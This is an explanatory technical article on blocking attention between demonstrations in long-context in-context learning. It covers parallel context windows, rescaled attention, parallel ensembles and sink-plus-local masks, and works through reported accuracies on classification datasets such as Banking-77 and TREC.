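# Blocking attention between distant demonstrations in long-context in-context learning

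## What does it mean to block attention between demonstrations?

A large language model can often perform a new task if its prompt contains worked examples of it. Each example, or demonstration, pairs an input with its correct output. The prompt ends with a new input, the test query, and the model must produce the correct output for it. This is called in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights, the numbers fixed by training. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) studied it in GPT-3, typically with 10 to 100 demonstrations because more would not fit in the 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) that GPT-3 could take in at a time.

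Later models accept tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, so one prompt can now hold hundreds or thousands of demonstrations. Researchers call this many-shot in-context learning. It takes a lot of computation because each token in an ordinary model can attend to, or draw information from, every token before it. The model therefore processes the 2,000th demonstration using the 1,999 before it. Several research teams have tested whether this is necessary by blocking each demonstration from attending to distant ones, or to any outside a small group, while still letting the test query attend to them all. How much accuracy remains helps determine whether long prompts can be processed with less computation. It is also evidence about how in-context learning works, such as whether a model finds the few demonstrations most like the test query or combines evidence from the whole prompt.

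Most of these experiments use short classification tasks, such as sorting customers' messages by intent. A prompt with six demonstrations might run as follows.

```
query: How do I switch on the card you sent me?
intent: activate my card
==
query: The cash machine can't read my card.
intent: card not working
==
query: My payment has been waiting since Monday.
intent: pending card payment
==
query: I left my wallet on the train.
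intent: lost or stolen card
==
query: I tried to add money and nothing happened.
intent: top up failed
==
query: The shop's terminal turned my card down.
intent: declined card payment
==
query: My new card has arrived, what now?
intent:
```

The layout and intents come from Banking-77, a dataset of bank customers' messages, but the messages here are made up. The correct continuation is "activate my card". The prompt doesn't explain the task, so the model has to infer from the pairs that it should name an intent, which intents exist, and how to distinguish, say, a card that needs activating from one that doesn't work.

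### One attention layer

The models in these experiments are transformers, an architecture introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani et al., 2017). A transformer represents each token as a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between tokens, and the rest of the computation processes each token separately.

From each token's current vector the layer computes three new ones: a query vector, a key and a value. (The query vector is a different thing from the test query. Every token has one.) To update token *i*, the layer compares its query vector $q_i$ with the key $\kappa_j$ of each token *j*, turns the resulting scores into attention weights, and adds up the values $v_j$ in those proportions:

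$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot \kappa_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, and the middle formula is the softmax function, which makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) calls this operation a "soft dictionary lookup". Attention returns a weighted average of all the entries, with the most weight on the best matches, whereas an ordinary dictionary returns only the entry whose key matches. Each layer runs several of these lookups in parallel, in units called heads, and each head computes queries, keys and values in its own way.

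A model that predicts the next token must not use tokens that come later. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this with a mask, which sets the score of every forbidden pair of tokens to minus infinity before the softmax. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the pair gets no weight. The remaining weights still sum to one, so blocking a pair also shifts its share of attention to the tokens the mask permits. The causal mask forbids only later tokens, and "full attention" in these experiments means attention with this mask and no other restriction.

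The three formulas don't depend on word order, so the model needs separate information about position. Vaswani and colleagues added a position vector to each token's embedding before the first layer. The GPT-2 and Jurassic-1 models learn their position vectors during training, while the LLaMA models use rotary embeddings, which adjust the queries and keys in every layer according to position.

The attention mask and the token positions can be chosen independently, and the experiments differ in how they assign positions. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, change the mask but keep every token at its ordinary position in the long prompt. Ratner, Levine and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel Context Windows for Large Language Models*, change both. To give a model with a short context window several windows' worth of demonstrations, they restart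 the position count for each group and give the test query the position just after the longest group. All the groups are then equally close to the query. A change in accuracy here could come from the mask, the repeated positions or the extra demonstrations.

Because the causal mask prevents tokens from drawing on later ones, the test query cannot alter the keys and values of the demonstrations before it. A system can therefore compute these once, store them in a key-value cache, and reuse them for any number of test queries. The cache is large. *Efficient Many-Shot In-Context Learning with Dynamic Block-Sparse Attention* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that it takes 0.125 MiB per token for Llama-3.1-8B, or 3.7 GB for a pool of demonstrations 30,000 tokens long. The test query gets information from the demonstrations only through these stored keys and values.

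### How demonstrations come to depend on one another

In the first layer, a token's key and value depend only on the token and its position. But that layer's output mixes in the values of earlier tokens, and the second layer computes its keys and values from this mixture. By the upper layers, the stored vectors for "declined card payment" in the prompt above can contain information from all five demonstrations before it. The same demonstration would have different vectors if it came first than if it came ninetieth. Contextualisation is the part of a demonstration's internal representation that comes from attending to other demonstrations.

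Some of the mixing happens inside a single demonstration, and in-context learning would hardly work without it. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) traced this mixing in three models of three to four billion parameters, using prompts of at most twelve sentences, each with one of two labels. They moved internal activations between prompts that differed only in one sentence or only in the labels, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that at each label token, the value carries the identity of the label and the key carries the class of the sentence before it. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class there by attending from the label back to its own sentence. About ninety heads in later layers then compare the class of the test query with the stored keys and copy the labels that match. The blocking experiments preserve the link between a sentence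 and its own label because they only block attention between whole demonstrations.

The masks stop information from passing between demonstrations. In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) found that information does pass this way in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model, on simple tasks such as naming a country's capital. They blocked selected links by replacing the keys and values passed along them with ones computed from a prompt of random words. In the lower layers, each demonstration's representation took in information from earlier ones, especially the one immediately before it. In the middle and upper layers, the last position of the prompt gathered the results. The importance of the lower-layer step varied by task. Their prompts held three or ten demonstrations, so the study doesn't show what happens with a thousand.

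### The mask as a rule on blocks

Suppose a prompt has *k* demonstrations, divided into *m* blocks of *b* demonstrations each, so that *k* = *mb*. Ratner and colleagues call such a block a window. Number the blocks from 1 to *m*, let *g*(*i*) be the number of the block that contains token *i*, and give the tokens of the test query the number *m* + 1. Token *i* may attend to token *j* if *j* does not come after *i* and at least one of these conditions holds:

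- *g*(*i*) = *m* + 1, so token *i* belongs to the test query;
- *g*(*j*) = *g*(*i*), so both tokens lie in the same block;
- *g*(*j*) = 1, in masks that have a sink block;
- *g*(*i*) − *r* ≤ *g*(*j*) < *g*(*i*), in masks that have *r* local blocks.

All other pairs get a score of minus infinity in every layer. The sink block is the first block of the prompt. Some masks let all later blocks attend to it because models place much of their attention on the first tokens of a text. The local blocks are the one or two just before the attending block. A mask that lets each block attend to only a few chosen blocks is a form of block-sparse attention.

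Xiao and colleagues compare four patterns, and Bertsch and colleagues test the same ones with some variants. The table below lists which other demonstrations each demonstration can attend to when the six banking demonstrations are split into three blocks of two. Each demonstration can also attend to its own earlier tokens. The last column adds a fourth block, with demonstrations 7 and 8.

| Pattern | Demonstration 2 (block 1) | Demonstration 4 (block 2) | Demonstration 6 (block 3) | Demonstration 8 (block 4) |
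|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attention | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 |
| Self only | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Sink + self | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 5 | 1, 2, 7 |
| Sink + local + self (one local block) | 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 5, 6, 7 |

In all four rows, the test query can attend to every demonstration. With only three blocks, the last pattern is the same as full attention, because the only blocks before block 3 are the sink block and one local block. The pattern starts to remove links at the fourth block, or at the fifth if there are two local blocks.

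A mask's severity therefore depends on the number of blocks. Bertsch and colleagues settled on a sink block and two local blocks. With blocks of *b* demonstrations, the last demonstration can then attend directly to 4*b* − 1 others. In a prompt of 500 demonstrations in blocks of 50, that is 199, compared with 499 under full attention. Causal attention permits 55 pairs of blocks in this prompt, counting each block's pair with itself, and the mask keeps 34 of them, or about 62%. With 3,000 demonstrations in 60 blocks, the same pattern keeps only 234 of 1,830 pairs, or about 13%.

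Information can also pass between distant blocks indirectly. Under this mask, block 10 attends to blocks 8 and 9, which by the second layer already hold some information from blocks 6 and 7. In the same way, information from block 2 can reach block 10 in four steps, one per layer, by passing through blocks 4, 6 and 8. When Vaswani and colleagues considered restricting attention to a neighbourhood, they noted that distant tokens would stay connected by a longer path. A model may or may not use these indirect paths.

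In isolated encoding, no block receives information from another, either directly or through intermediaries. Of the four patterns, only "self only" is isolated, since "sink + self" passes the contents of the first block to all the others. The windows of Ratner and colleagues are also isolated in this sense. They all attend to a shared start-of-text marker, but the marker comes before every demonstration, so under the causal mask it cannot carry information about any of them.

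### What a result can mean

Under full attention, adding demonstrations gives the test query more examples to draw on and also gives later demonstrations more predecessors to take context from. A block mask allows these two effects to be varied separately. Bertsch and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations *k* constant and vary the block size *b*, which changes how much context demonstrations can take from one another during encoding while the test query keeps the same set. They also hold *b* constant and vary *k*, which gives the test query more demonstrations without making any block larger.

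If accuracy falls when a mask removes certain attention links, those links mattered to this model, but the fall doesn't show why. The models in these experiments were not retrained with the masks, so accuracy could fall because the mask blocked useful information from passing between demonstrations, or because the model had never been trained under such a mask. If accuracy holds, the model didn't need the links for this task with these demonstrations. The unmasked model might still use them, and reach the answer another way when they are removed.

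There are three accounts of what the model does with its demonstrations, and they differ in which links carry the work.

Bertsch and colleagues use **retrieval in context** for the idea that attention selects examples, so that the model draws mainly on the few demonstrations most like the test query. For example, the query "My new card has arrived, what now?" resembles the first demonstration in the banking prompt, so most of the attention weight would go to that demonstration and the model would copy its label. If this is right, a longer prompt helps because it is more likely to contain a close match.

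**Aggregation during encoding** means that the model combines information across demonstrations before it reaches the test query. The second banking demonstration, "card not working", follows one about activation, so its stored vectors might represent a faulty card as distinct from an inactive one. The model would then have partly separated the two intents before it reached any test query. This requires attention between demonstrations.

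**Aggregation at the query** means that the test query combines information from many demonstrations by attending to them. Suppose a prompt has thirty messages about activation, none very close to the test query. Each could receive a little attention weight, and the model could predict their shared label because the weights add up. This requires only that the test query can attend to the demonstrations, which every mask in the table allows.

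These accounts can all be true of the same model. There is also no sharp line between retrieval in context and aggregation at the query. Both are the weighted sum of values in the attention formula, but retrieval puts most of the weight on a few demonstrations, while aggregation spreads it over many.

### The datasets and the scoring

Five English classification datasets recur in this work. TREC and TREC-fine contain the same questions, labeled by the type of answer they call for, with coarse labels in TREC and finer ones in TREC-fine. The other three contain requests to assistants or service desks, labeled by intent. The label counts and lengths below are from Bertsch and colleagues, and the last column is the expected accuracy of uniform random guessing.

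| Dataset | Material | Labels | Average demonstration, in tokens | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC | questions, coarse types | 6 | 22.7 | 16.7% |
| TREC-fine | questions, fine types | 50 | 23.7 | 2.0% |
| NLU | requests to a conversational assistant | 68 | 20.7 | 1.5% |
| Banking-77 | messages to a bank | 77 | 27.4 | 1.3% |
| Clinic-150 | requests in ten domains | 151 | 22.3 | 0.7% |

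Clinic-150 has 150 intents plus an out-of-scope label, so Bertsch and colleagues count 151 labels and Ratner and colleagues count 150. The demonstrations are short enough that Xiao and colleagues fit 2,400 from Banking-77 into a 90,000-token prompt. Bertsch and colleagues score only 250 test queries per dataset, so one answer changes accuracy by 0.4 percentage points. They average over ten random orderings of the training data to make the results more stable.

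A model that writes freely may answer with an intent that is not on the list. To prevent this, Bertsch et al., Ratner et al. and Xiao et al. all use constrained decoding, which at each step permits only tokens that could lead to a valid label. If the six intents in the banking prompt were the whole list and the model began its answer with "card", it could only continue with "not working". Ratner et al. adopted the method because scoring every label in full takes a lot of compute when there are many labels. They acknowledge that it can give slightly different results, since the model picks the first token before scoring the whole label.

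Constrained decoding also changes what accuracy measures. Demonstrations can teach a model which labels exist, but the constraint already supplies much of that knowledge. When Bertsch and colleagues removed the constraint for their Llama-2 models, accuracy dropped, most of all on the datasets with many labels, though the general trends stayed the same. They also ran two larger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, on Clinic-150 without the constraint. At least some of the gain from extra demonstrations came from these models producing fewer invalid labels, and the number of invalid labels kept falling after accuracy had levelled off.

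## Can a model learn from groups of examples that were read separately?

Block masks began as a way around short context windows. A 2,048-token window, like GPT-3's, holds about 74 Banking-77 demonstrations, too few to show each of the 77 intents once. In late 2022, two teams proposed similar solutions that split the demonstrations into blocks small enough to fit the window and encode each block separately. Ratner and colleagues called their version parallel context windows. *Structured Prompting* (Hao, Sun and colleagues, 2022) added a correction to the attention weights.

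### Reusing the position numbers

Parallel context windows use the "self only" mask from the table above. Positions are harder to handle than the mask, because a model with 2,048 learned position vectors has none for the 2,049th token, and models with rotary embeddings lose accuracy beyond the length they were trained on. Ratner and colleagues therefore restart the position count in every block.

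Suppose the model has *N* positions and the test query needs *T* tokens. Each block can then hold *C* = *N* − *T* tokens, and *m* blocks plus the test query come to *mC* + *T* tokens. Token *i* of this long prompt gets the position

$$p(i) = \begin{cases} ((i-1) \bmod C) + 1 & \text{if } 1 \le i \le mC \\ i - (m-1)C & \text{if } mC < i \le mC + T \end{cases}$$

Suppose a small model has eight positions, and its prompt has three blocks of six tokens followed by a test query of two tokens, for a total of 20. The tokens in each block get positions 1 to 6. The test query's tokens, numbers 19 and 20, get positions 19 − 12 = 7 and 20 − 12 = 8, so no token has a position above eight.

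Within a block, the input is like what the model saw in training, because the mask hides the other tokens with the same positions. But the test query can attend to three tokens at position 6, directly before it, whereas in training there was only one.

The formula assumes blocks of equal length, but real demonstrations vary in length. Ratner and colleagues put the same number of demonstrations in every block and swapped long ones for short ones until the block lengths roughly matched. They also tried making all blocks end at the same position, but a common start worked better for in-context learning. Giving each block its own start-of-text marker lowered accuracy, so all the blocks share one.

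### What three blocks added

The main experiment compared an ordinary prompt that filled one context window with demonstrations to three blocks of that size. It covered 15 classification datasets and nine models, from GPT-2 Large with 0.75 billion parameters to Jurassic-1 Jumbo with 178 billion. For most models, Ratner and colleagues drew 30 random sets of demonstrations and scored up to 250 test queries, but they halved both numbers for the three largest. The number of demonstrations that three blocks add depends on how long each demonstration is. On SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled positive or negative, one block holds 68 demonstrations for Jurassic-1 and 48 for LLaMA.

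The table gives average accuracy in per cent for three of the nine models. AGNews sorts news articles into four topics.

| Dataset | Labels | Jurassic-1 17B, one block | Three blocks | LLaMA 6.7B, one block | Three blocks | LLaMA 65B, one block | Three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 2 | 95.2 | 95.6 | 93.9 | 94.6 | 94.1 | 93.8 |
| AGNews | 4 | 81.4 | 82.7 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 84.1 | 84.3 |
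| TREC | 6 | 86.5 | 88.7 | 83.2 | 82.9 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| TREC-fine | 50 | 63.3 | 71.8 | 54.6 | 52.6 | 64.4 | 67.7 |
| NLU | 68 | 72.1 | 81.9 | 61.6 | 63.6 | 73.5 | 81.1 |
| Banking-77 | 77 | 55.2 | 69.1 | 46.3 | 53.0 | 54.5 | 67.8 |
| Clinic-150 | 150 | 68.9 | 78.6 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 71.8 | 78.9 |

With six or fewer labels, the gains are mostly small and often within the noise, and a few scores fall. On Subj, which separates subjective from objective sentences, the 7.5-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 fell from 84.1% to 79.1%. On datasets with more than six labels, the gains are large, averaging 7.4, 8.2 and 8.7 points for the three Jurassic-1 models and 2.3, 5.3, 6.7 and 7.1 points for the four LLaMA models, from smallest to largest. The smallest LLaMA lost 2.7 points on Clinic-150, a statistically significant drop, and 2.0 on TREC-fine, where every larger LLaMA gained.

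Datasets with many labels also differ from those with few in subject and style, so Ratner and colleagues compared coarse and fine labels for the same texts. On the TREC questions, the Jurassic-1 models gained an average of 2.6 points with 6 labels and 8.1 with 50. On the NLU requests, they gained 2.5 points with 18 labels and 9.0 with 68. The number of labels itself therefore seems to affect the gain.

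One likely reason is that a single block leaves out many labels. Suppose each block holds 50 Banking-77 demonstrations, and each demonstration is equally likely to have any of the 77 intents. The chance that a given intent is missing is (76/77)⁵⁰, or about 52%, for one block and (76/77)¹⁵⁰, or about 14%, for all three. Going from one block to three would therefore raise the share of test queries whose intent appears in the prompt from 48% to 86%. With only two labels, a single block would almost certainly contain both. Constrained decoding reduces the effect of missing labels, but the model still has only the name of any intent that no demonstration shows.

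Position may explain another part of the gain. Ratner and colleagues found that the GPT-2 models seemed to fail more often with the ordinary prompt when the right label came early, far from the test query. Restarting the positions for each block brings more demonstrations close to the query. For GPT-2 Large on AGNews, using three blocks put a demonstration with the right label nearer to the test query in 62% of cases. The gain in those cases was 19.4 points, compared with about 10 over the whole test set. At least for this small model, the benefit came partly from the demonstrations' positions.

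Each added block helps less than the one before. The 17-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 scored 55.2% on Banking-77 with one block, 64.5% with two, 69.1% with three and 70.9% with four. In a separate test with up to eight blocks, accuracy on AGNews and on DBPedia, which has 14 labels, stopped rising at about six, while accuracy on SST-2 fell. Ratner and colleagues put the point of diminishing returns at five to seven blocks, depending on the task. They didn't run this longer test on Banking-77 or Clinic-150, where more demonstrations would have helped most. They also saw little practical reason to go further, because someone with that many labelled examples could fine-tune the model instead.

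### Keeping the test query from being drowned out

Hao and colleagues worried that joining too many blocks would make the model attend mostly to the demonstrations and hardly to the test query, the message it has to classify. The test query attends to its own tokens as well as to the demonstrations, so each added block takes some weight away from the query's tokens.

Their remedy is rescaled attention. When a token of the test query attends, the model multiplies the exponential terms of the test query's own tokens by the number of blocks:

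$$w_{ij} = \frac{c_j\, e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_l c_l\, e^{s_{il}}}, \qquad c_j = \begin{cases} m & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to the test query} \\ 1 & \text{if token } j \text{ belongs to a demonstration} \end{cases}$$

Suppose each block contains two tokens, with scores of 1 and 0, and the test query has a single token with a score of 1. The exponentials of 1 and 0 are 2.72 and 1, so each block contributes 3.72 to the sum.

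| Setting | Sum over demonstrations | Sum over the test query | Test query's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One block | 3.72 | 2.72 | 42% |
| Five blocks, ordinary softmax | 18.59 | 2.72 | 13% |
| Five blocks, rescaled attention | 18.59 | 13.59 | 42% |

In this example, the five blocks together receive the weight that one block had before, and a block with better matches still gets more of it than the others. *A Survey on Transformer Context Extension* (2025) describes the method as reducing the weight of the demonstrations. The result is the same, because dividing the demonstrations' terms by *m* gives the same proportions as multiplying the test query's terms by *m*.

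Hao and colleagues tested other multipliers and found that the exact number of blocks worked better than nearby values. Accuracy was much lower without one. Larger models were less sensitive to the multiplier's value. Ratner and colleagues noted that they got large gains without any rescaling, but they mostly used three blocks, which dilute the test query's share less. In the example, that share would be 20% with three blocks and 13% with five.

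The two methods also align blocks of unequal length differently. If one block has 90 tokens and another has 100, parallel context windows give the shorter block positions 1 to 90 and start the test query at 101, which leaves a gap of ten positions. Structured prompting aligns blocks on the right, so the shorter block gets positions 11 to 100 and every block ends directly before the test query. To avoid padding, Hao and colleagues could fill a block from right to left and cut off the beginning of the last demonstration added if it didn't fit. Right alignment with this cutting raised the average over five datasets from 70.9% to 72.5% in a seven-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an open multilingual model, but only from 75.4% to 75.6% in another model of similar size. The choice of alignment seems to matter little, which may be why Ratner and colleagues could use left alignment.

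Isolating the blocks also reduces computation. Attention among *k* demonstrations takes computation proportional to *k*². Splitting them into *m* equal blocks reduces this to *k*²/*m*, because each block takes (*k*/*m*)². Ten blocks therefore need a tenth of the computation. If block size stays fixed as the number of blocks grows, the total grows in proportion to *k*. The test query still attends to every demonstration, but the computation for this grows linearly with or without blocks.

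Hao and colleagues first tested models of 1.3, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, with up to 1,000 demonstrations, and reported typical gains of three to five points on text classification. On TREC, the 13-billion-parameter model rose from 81.4% with 116 demonstrations to 85.1% with 1,000, and the standard deviation across random draws fell from 3.5 points to 0.8. More demonstrations didn't always help. On AGNews, the 6.7-billion-parameter model scored 76.7% with 23 demonstrations and 75.7% with 200, though the results at 23 varied so much between draws that the difference means little.

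Hao and colleagues then ran the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM on eight classification datasets and two multiple-choice ones. The average score was 70.9% with half a context window of demonstrations, 75.9% with a full one, 76.9% with three blocks and 77.4% with five. Filling the second half of the window added 5.0 points, while four more windows of demonstrations added 1.5. Much of the 5.0-point gain came from one dataset, TREC, where the score jumped from 61.2% to 88.6%. None of their classification tasks had more than 14 labels, so they did not test the many-label datasets on which parallel context windows gained most.

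### Is it more than averaging several predictions?

In both sets of experiments, the new method used more demonstrations than its baseline. Banking-77 accuracy rose by 13.9 points when the 17-billion-parameter Jurassic-1 received three blocks, but the model also received three times as many demonstrations. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2023) called this comparison unequal in *Revisiting Parallel Context Windows* and proposed a baseline that uses the same demonstrations without changing the mask or the positions.

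The baseline, called a parallel ensemble, runs the model on the test query once for each block, with only that block in the prompt. It then takes a weighted sum of each label's scores across the runs. Suppose three runs score the labels "activate my card" and "card not working", the first label is correct, and only the first block contains a demonstration of it. The first run might score the labels 4 and 1, while the other two score them 1 and 2. A majority vote would pick the wrong label, but with equal weights the sums are 6 and 5, so the ensemble picks the right one. The ensemble can therefore benefit from a demonstration that appears in only one run's prompt.

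Yang and colleagues compared the two methods on 11 of the datasets from the original study. They used three blocks with LLaMA 7B and with Vicuna 13B, a LLaMA model fine-tuned on conversations. Some of the results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Dataset | LLaMA 7B, one prompt | Parallel windows | Parallel ensemble | Vicuna 13B, one prompt | Parallel windows | Parallel ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
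| AGNews | 86.9 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 81.2 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| TREC | 82.5 | 73.7 | 73.4 | 79.3 | 64.9 | 66.6 |
| TREC-fine | 52.6 | 44.5 | 55.4 | 54.4 | 54.6 | 55.4 |
| NLU | 60.3 | 59.0 | 59.0 | 65.3 | 73.6 | 73.6 |
| Banking-77 | 41.8 | 46.7 | 46.6 | 44.8 | 52.5 | 52.4 |
| Clinic-150 | 62.0 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 64.5 | 68.1 | 68.2 |

The two methods differ by 0.3 points or less in 19 of the 22 comparisons across both models and all 11 datasets. The large losses on TREC also appear with both methods. Yang and colleagues concluded from this that parallel context windows are simply a weighted ensemble of the blocks.

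The attention formula gives that idea some support. Consider one attention head in one layer. Let $Z_g$ be the sum of the exponential terms over block *g* and $\bar v_g$ the weighted average of that block's values, and let $Z_x$ and $\bar v_x$ be the same quantities for the test query's own tokens. If the test query could see only block *g*, the head's output would be

$$o_g = \frac{Z_g \bar v_g + Z_x \bar v_x}{Z_g + Z_x}$$

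With all *m* blocks and the rescaling of Hao and colleagues, the output is

$$o = \frac{\sum_g Z_g \bar v_g + m Z_x \bar v_x}{\sum_g Z_g + m Z_x} = \sum_g \frac{Z_g + Z_x}{\sum_h (Z_h + Z_x)}\, o_g$$

Given the same query vectors, rescaled attention returns exactly a weighted average of the outputs that the separate blocks would have produced. Parallel context windows count the test query's own terms once instead of *m* times, so their output differs from such an average by giving the demonstrations more weight.

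The identity holds only within a layer. Structured prompting and parallel context windows both pass one mixed vector to the next layer, where it affects how the test query attends to every block. A parallel ensemble keeps *m* separate versions of the test query through all the layers and combines only their final scores. Only the first two methods therefore let information from one block affect how the test query attends to another.

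On short labels, the accuracies suggest that models mostly don't make use of that possibility. But two methods can both score 68.0% while making different mistakes. Counting how often they give the same answer to the same test query would be a stricter test, but Yang and colleagues report only the accuracies. They also tested no model above 13 billion parameters, whereas the gains in the original study grew with model size. They found that parallel windows do harm when answers need several steps of reasoning, and such answers may depend more on how the blocks interact.

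TREC-fine on LLaMA 7B looks like a clear exception, with parallel windows scoring 44.5% and the ensemble 55.4%. If the result is real, combining the blocks inside the model lowered the score by about 11 points. But the ensemble's entry is 55.4%, with a deviation of 4.9 points, for both models. Two different models are unlikely to have exactly the same mean and deviation, so one entry may be a copy of the other. The exception could therefore be a clerical error, and it shouldn't count for much unless someone repeats the run.

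The two teams' conflicting results for parallel windows are a larger reason for caution. On Clinic-150 with the smallest LLaMA, Ratner and colleagues found that switching from ordinary prompts to parallel windows lowered accuracy from 60.9% to 58.2%, while Yang and colleagues found that it raised accuracy from 62.0% to 68.0%. On TREC with the same model, the first team found almost no change and the second a loss of nearly nine points. The teams' results for ordinary prompts differ by only about a point or less on both datasets, so the disagreement must come from how each team ran the parallel blocks or scored their answers. Yang and colleagues used the same prompt formats, but they ran the models with weights rounded to eight bits and scored up to 1,000 test queries. Neither difference obviously explains a gap of ten points.

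Later work makes the ensemble look stronger, at least as a practical method. In *Divide, Reweight, and Conquer*, Huang, Huang and Huang (2024) gave every method the same 32 demonstrations, which removes the objection about unequal numbers. They split the demonstrations into blocks of two, four or eight, ran the model on each block separately, and took a weighted sum of the output scores. They tuned the weights for each half of the ensemble on the demonstrations left out of that half. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of hard tasks, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.6% with all 32 demonstrations in one prompt, 47.5% with the weighted sum, and 47.7% with a version that kept or dropped each block. Gemma-7B gained more, rising from 37.1% to 42.8% with the keep-or-drop version. A majority vote over the blocks' answers scored 44.1% to 45.2% on Llama-3.1-8B, slightly below the single prompt. Huang and colleagues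 report that equal weights also beat the single prompt, so tuning doesn't explain the whole gain. They didn't compare their method with parallel context windows.

### Many demonstrations in newer models

Hao and colleagues expected their method's advantage to be limited to saving memory once models could handle long sequences well. Llama-3.1-8B accepts 128,000 tokens, so demonstrations that once needed several blocks now fit in one ordinary prompt. In *Attention Entropy is a Key Factor*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used this model to compare full attention with isolated blocks on the same demonstrations, without fine-tuning. They averaged the classification results over the five datasets described earlier. A prompt of 16,000 tokens holds very roughly 600 to 800 demonstrations of average length from those datasets. The model generated its answers without constrained decoding.

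They report accuracy by number of blocks. Sorting the same figures by block length makes them comparable with the 2022 experiments. The number of blocks is in brackets.

| Tokens per block | 4,000 tokens in total | 8,000 tokens in total | 16,000 tokens in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole prompt, full attention | 55.2% (1) | 66.0% (1) | 72.2% (1) |
| 8,000 | – | 66.0% (1) | 70.2% (2) |
| 4,000 | 55.2% (1) | 63.6% (2) | 67.8% (4) |
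| 2,000 | 50.8% (2) | 57.2% (4) | 60.2% (8) |
| 1,000 | 36.4% (4) | 44.4% (8) | 46.4% (16) |
| 500 | 29.2% (8) | 34.0% (16) | 33.6% (32) |
| 250 | 21.0% (16) | 17.4% (32) | 19.8% (64) |

The row for 4,000 tokens, read from left to right, repeats the comparison that Ratner and colleagues made. The model scores 55.2% with one full block, 63.6% with two and 67.8% with four, so it gains from demonstrations in blocks that it processed separately. The last column adds a baseline that was impossible in 2022, full attention over the same 16,000 tokens, which scores 72.2%. The four blocks therefore achieve about three quarters of the improvement that the extra demonstrations give under full attention, with roughly a quarter of the attention computation.

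The gain also depends on block length. With blocks of 1,000 tokens, quadrupling the number of demonstrations adds ten points. With blocks of 500 tokens, the gain stops after the first doubling, and with blocks of 250 there is none. The shorter blocks were also more numerous, up to 64 of them, so these results don't separate the harm caused by length from the harm caused by number. Zhang and colleagues saw similar trends in the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, in Mistral-7B and in Qwen2-7B. The 2022 experiments had used the favourable setup of a few blocks, each as full as the model allowed. Hao and colleagues had already noticed that fuller blocks did better.

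More recent attempts keep the isolated blocks and adjust how the test query attends to them. *APE* (Yang, Chen and Chen, 2025) uses a scaling factor related to the rescaled attention of Hao and colleagues, which in effect divides the demonstrations' total by the number of blocks. APE instead raises that total to a power between zero and one, chosen by a search on a small validation set. It also sharpens the test query's attention to the demonstrations and puts one shared prefix before all the blocks. With five demonstrations, each processed alone, plain parallel windows averaged 68.0% on TriviaQA across four models, and APE with all three changes averaged 72.6%. The scaling factor contributed 1.6 of those 4.6 points.

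The same team also tested many demonstrations, using 32,000-token prompts on four tasks from LOFT, a benchmark for long-context models. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 40.3% with full attention and 39.2% with adjusted isolated encoding of the same prompts. This small gap is weak evidence that isolated encoding loses little accuracy, because full attention with only half the demonstrations already reached 38.1%, so the second half had little to add under any method. The scores also move in steps of about 1.1 points, which is consistent with 90 test queries per task. If so, full attention and isolated blocks differ by four answers out of 360. Yang, Chen and Chen left plain parallel windows out of this comparison, so it doesn't show how much of the accuracy depends on their adjustments.

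## How much accuracy survives when the number of examples stays the same?

Bertsch and colleagues found that, under full attention, going from 10 to 1,000 demonstrations raised one Llama-2 model's accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across the five classification datasets. They expected most of this gain to come from the test query having more demonstrations available, and little from the context that demonstrations give one another. If so, they reasoned, some mask should cut most of the long-range attention between demonstrations with little or no loss of accuracy.

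They tested this with their mask of one sink block and two local blocks, on two versions of the seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 that other teams had trained further to handle longer prompts. These models, Llama2-32k and Llama2-80k, are named for the approximate number of tokens each can take in. The mask changes neither the weights nor the token positions, so the masked and unmasked runs differ only in what the demonstrations can attend to.

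### How much the mask removes

The following counts are calculated from the definition of the mask, not taken from the paper. Suppose there are 500 demonstrations in ten blocks of 50. Under full attention, the first demonstration can attend to no others and the last can attend to 499, so the average is 499/2 = 249.5.

Under the mask, a demonstration can attend to the earlier ones in its own block, which number 49/2 = 24.5 on average. It can also attend to all of the demonstrations in up to three earlier blocks. Block 1 has no earlier block, block 2 has one, block 3 has two, and blocks 4 to 10 each have access to three (the sink block and two local ones). The average is (0 + 1 + 2 + 7 × 3)/10 = 2.4 blocks, or 120 demonstrations. Each demonstration can therefore attend to an average of 144.5 others, compared with 249.5 without the mask, so 58% of the direct links between demonstrations remain.

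For any prompt of at least three blocks, the average number of others that a demonstration can attend to is

$$\bar n = \frac{b-1}{2} + b\left(3 - \frac{6}{m}\right)$$

With blocks of 50, this gives:

| Demonstrations (*k*) | Average under full attention | Average under the mask | Links that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 74.5 | 74.5 | 100% |
| 500 | 249.5 | 144.5 | 58% |
| 1,000 | 499.5 | 159.5 | 32% |
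| 3,000 | 1,499.5 | 169.5 | 11% |

The shares are slightly lower than the 62% and 13% obtained by counting pairs of blocks, because that count includes every token pair within a block, even though the causal mask removes about half of them.

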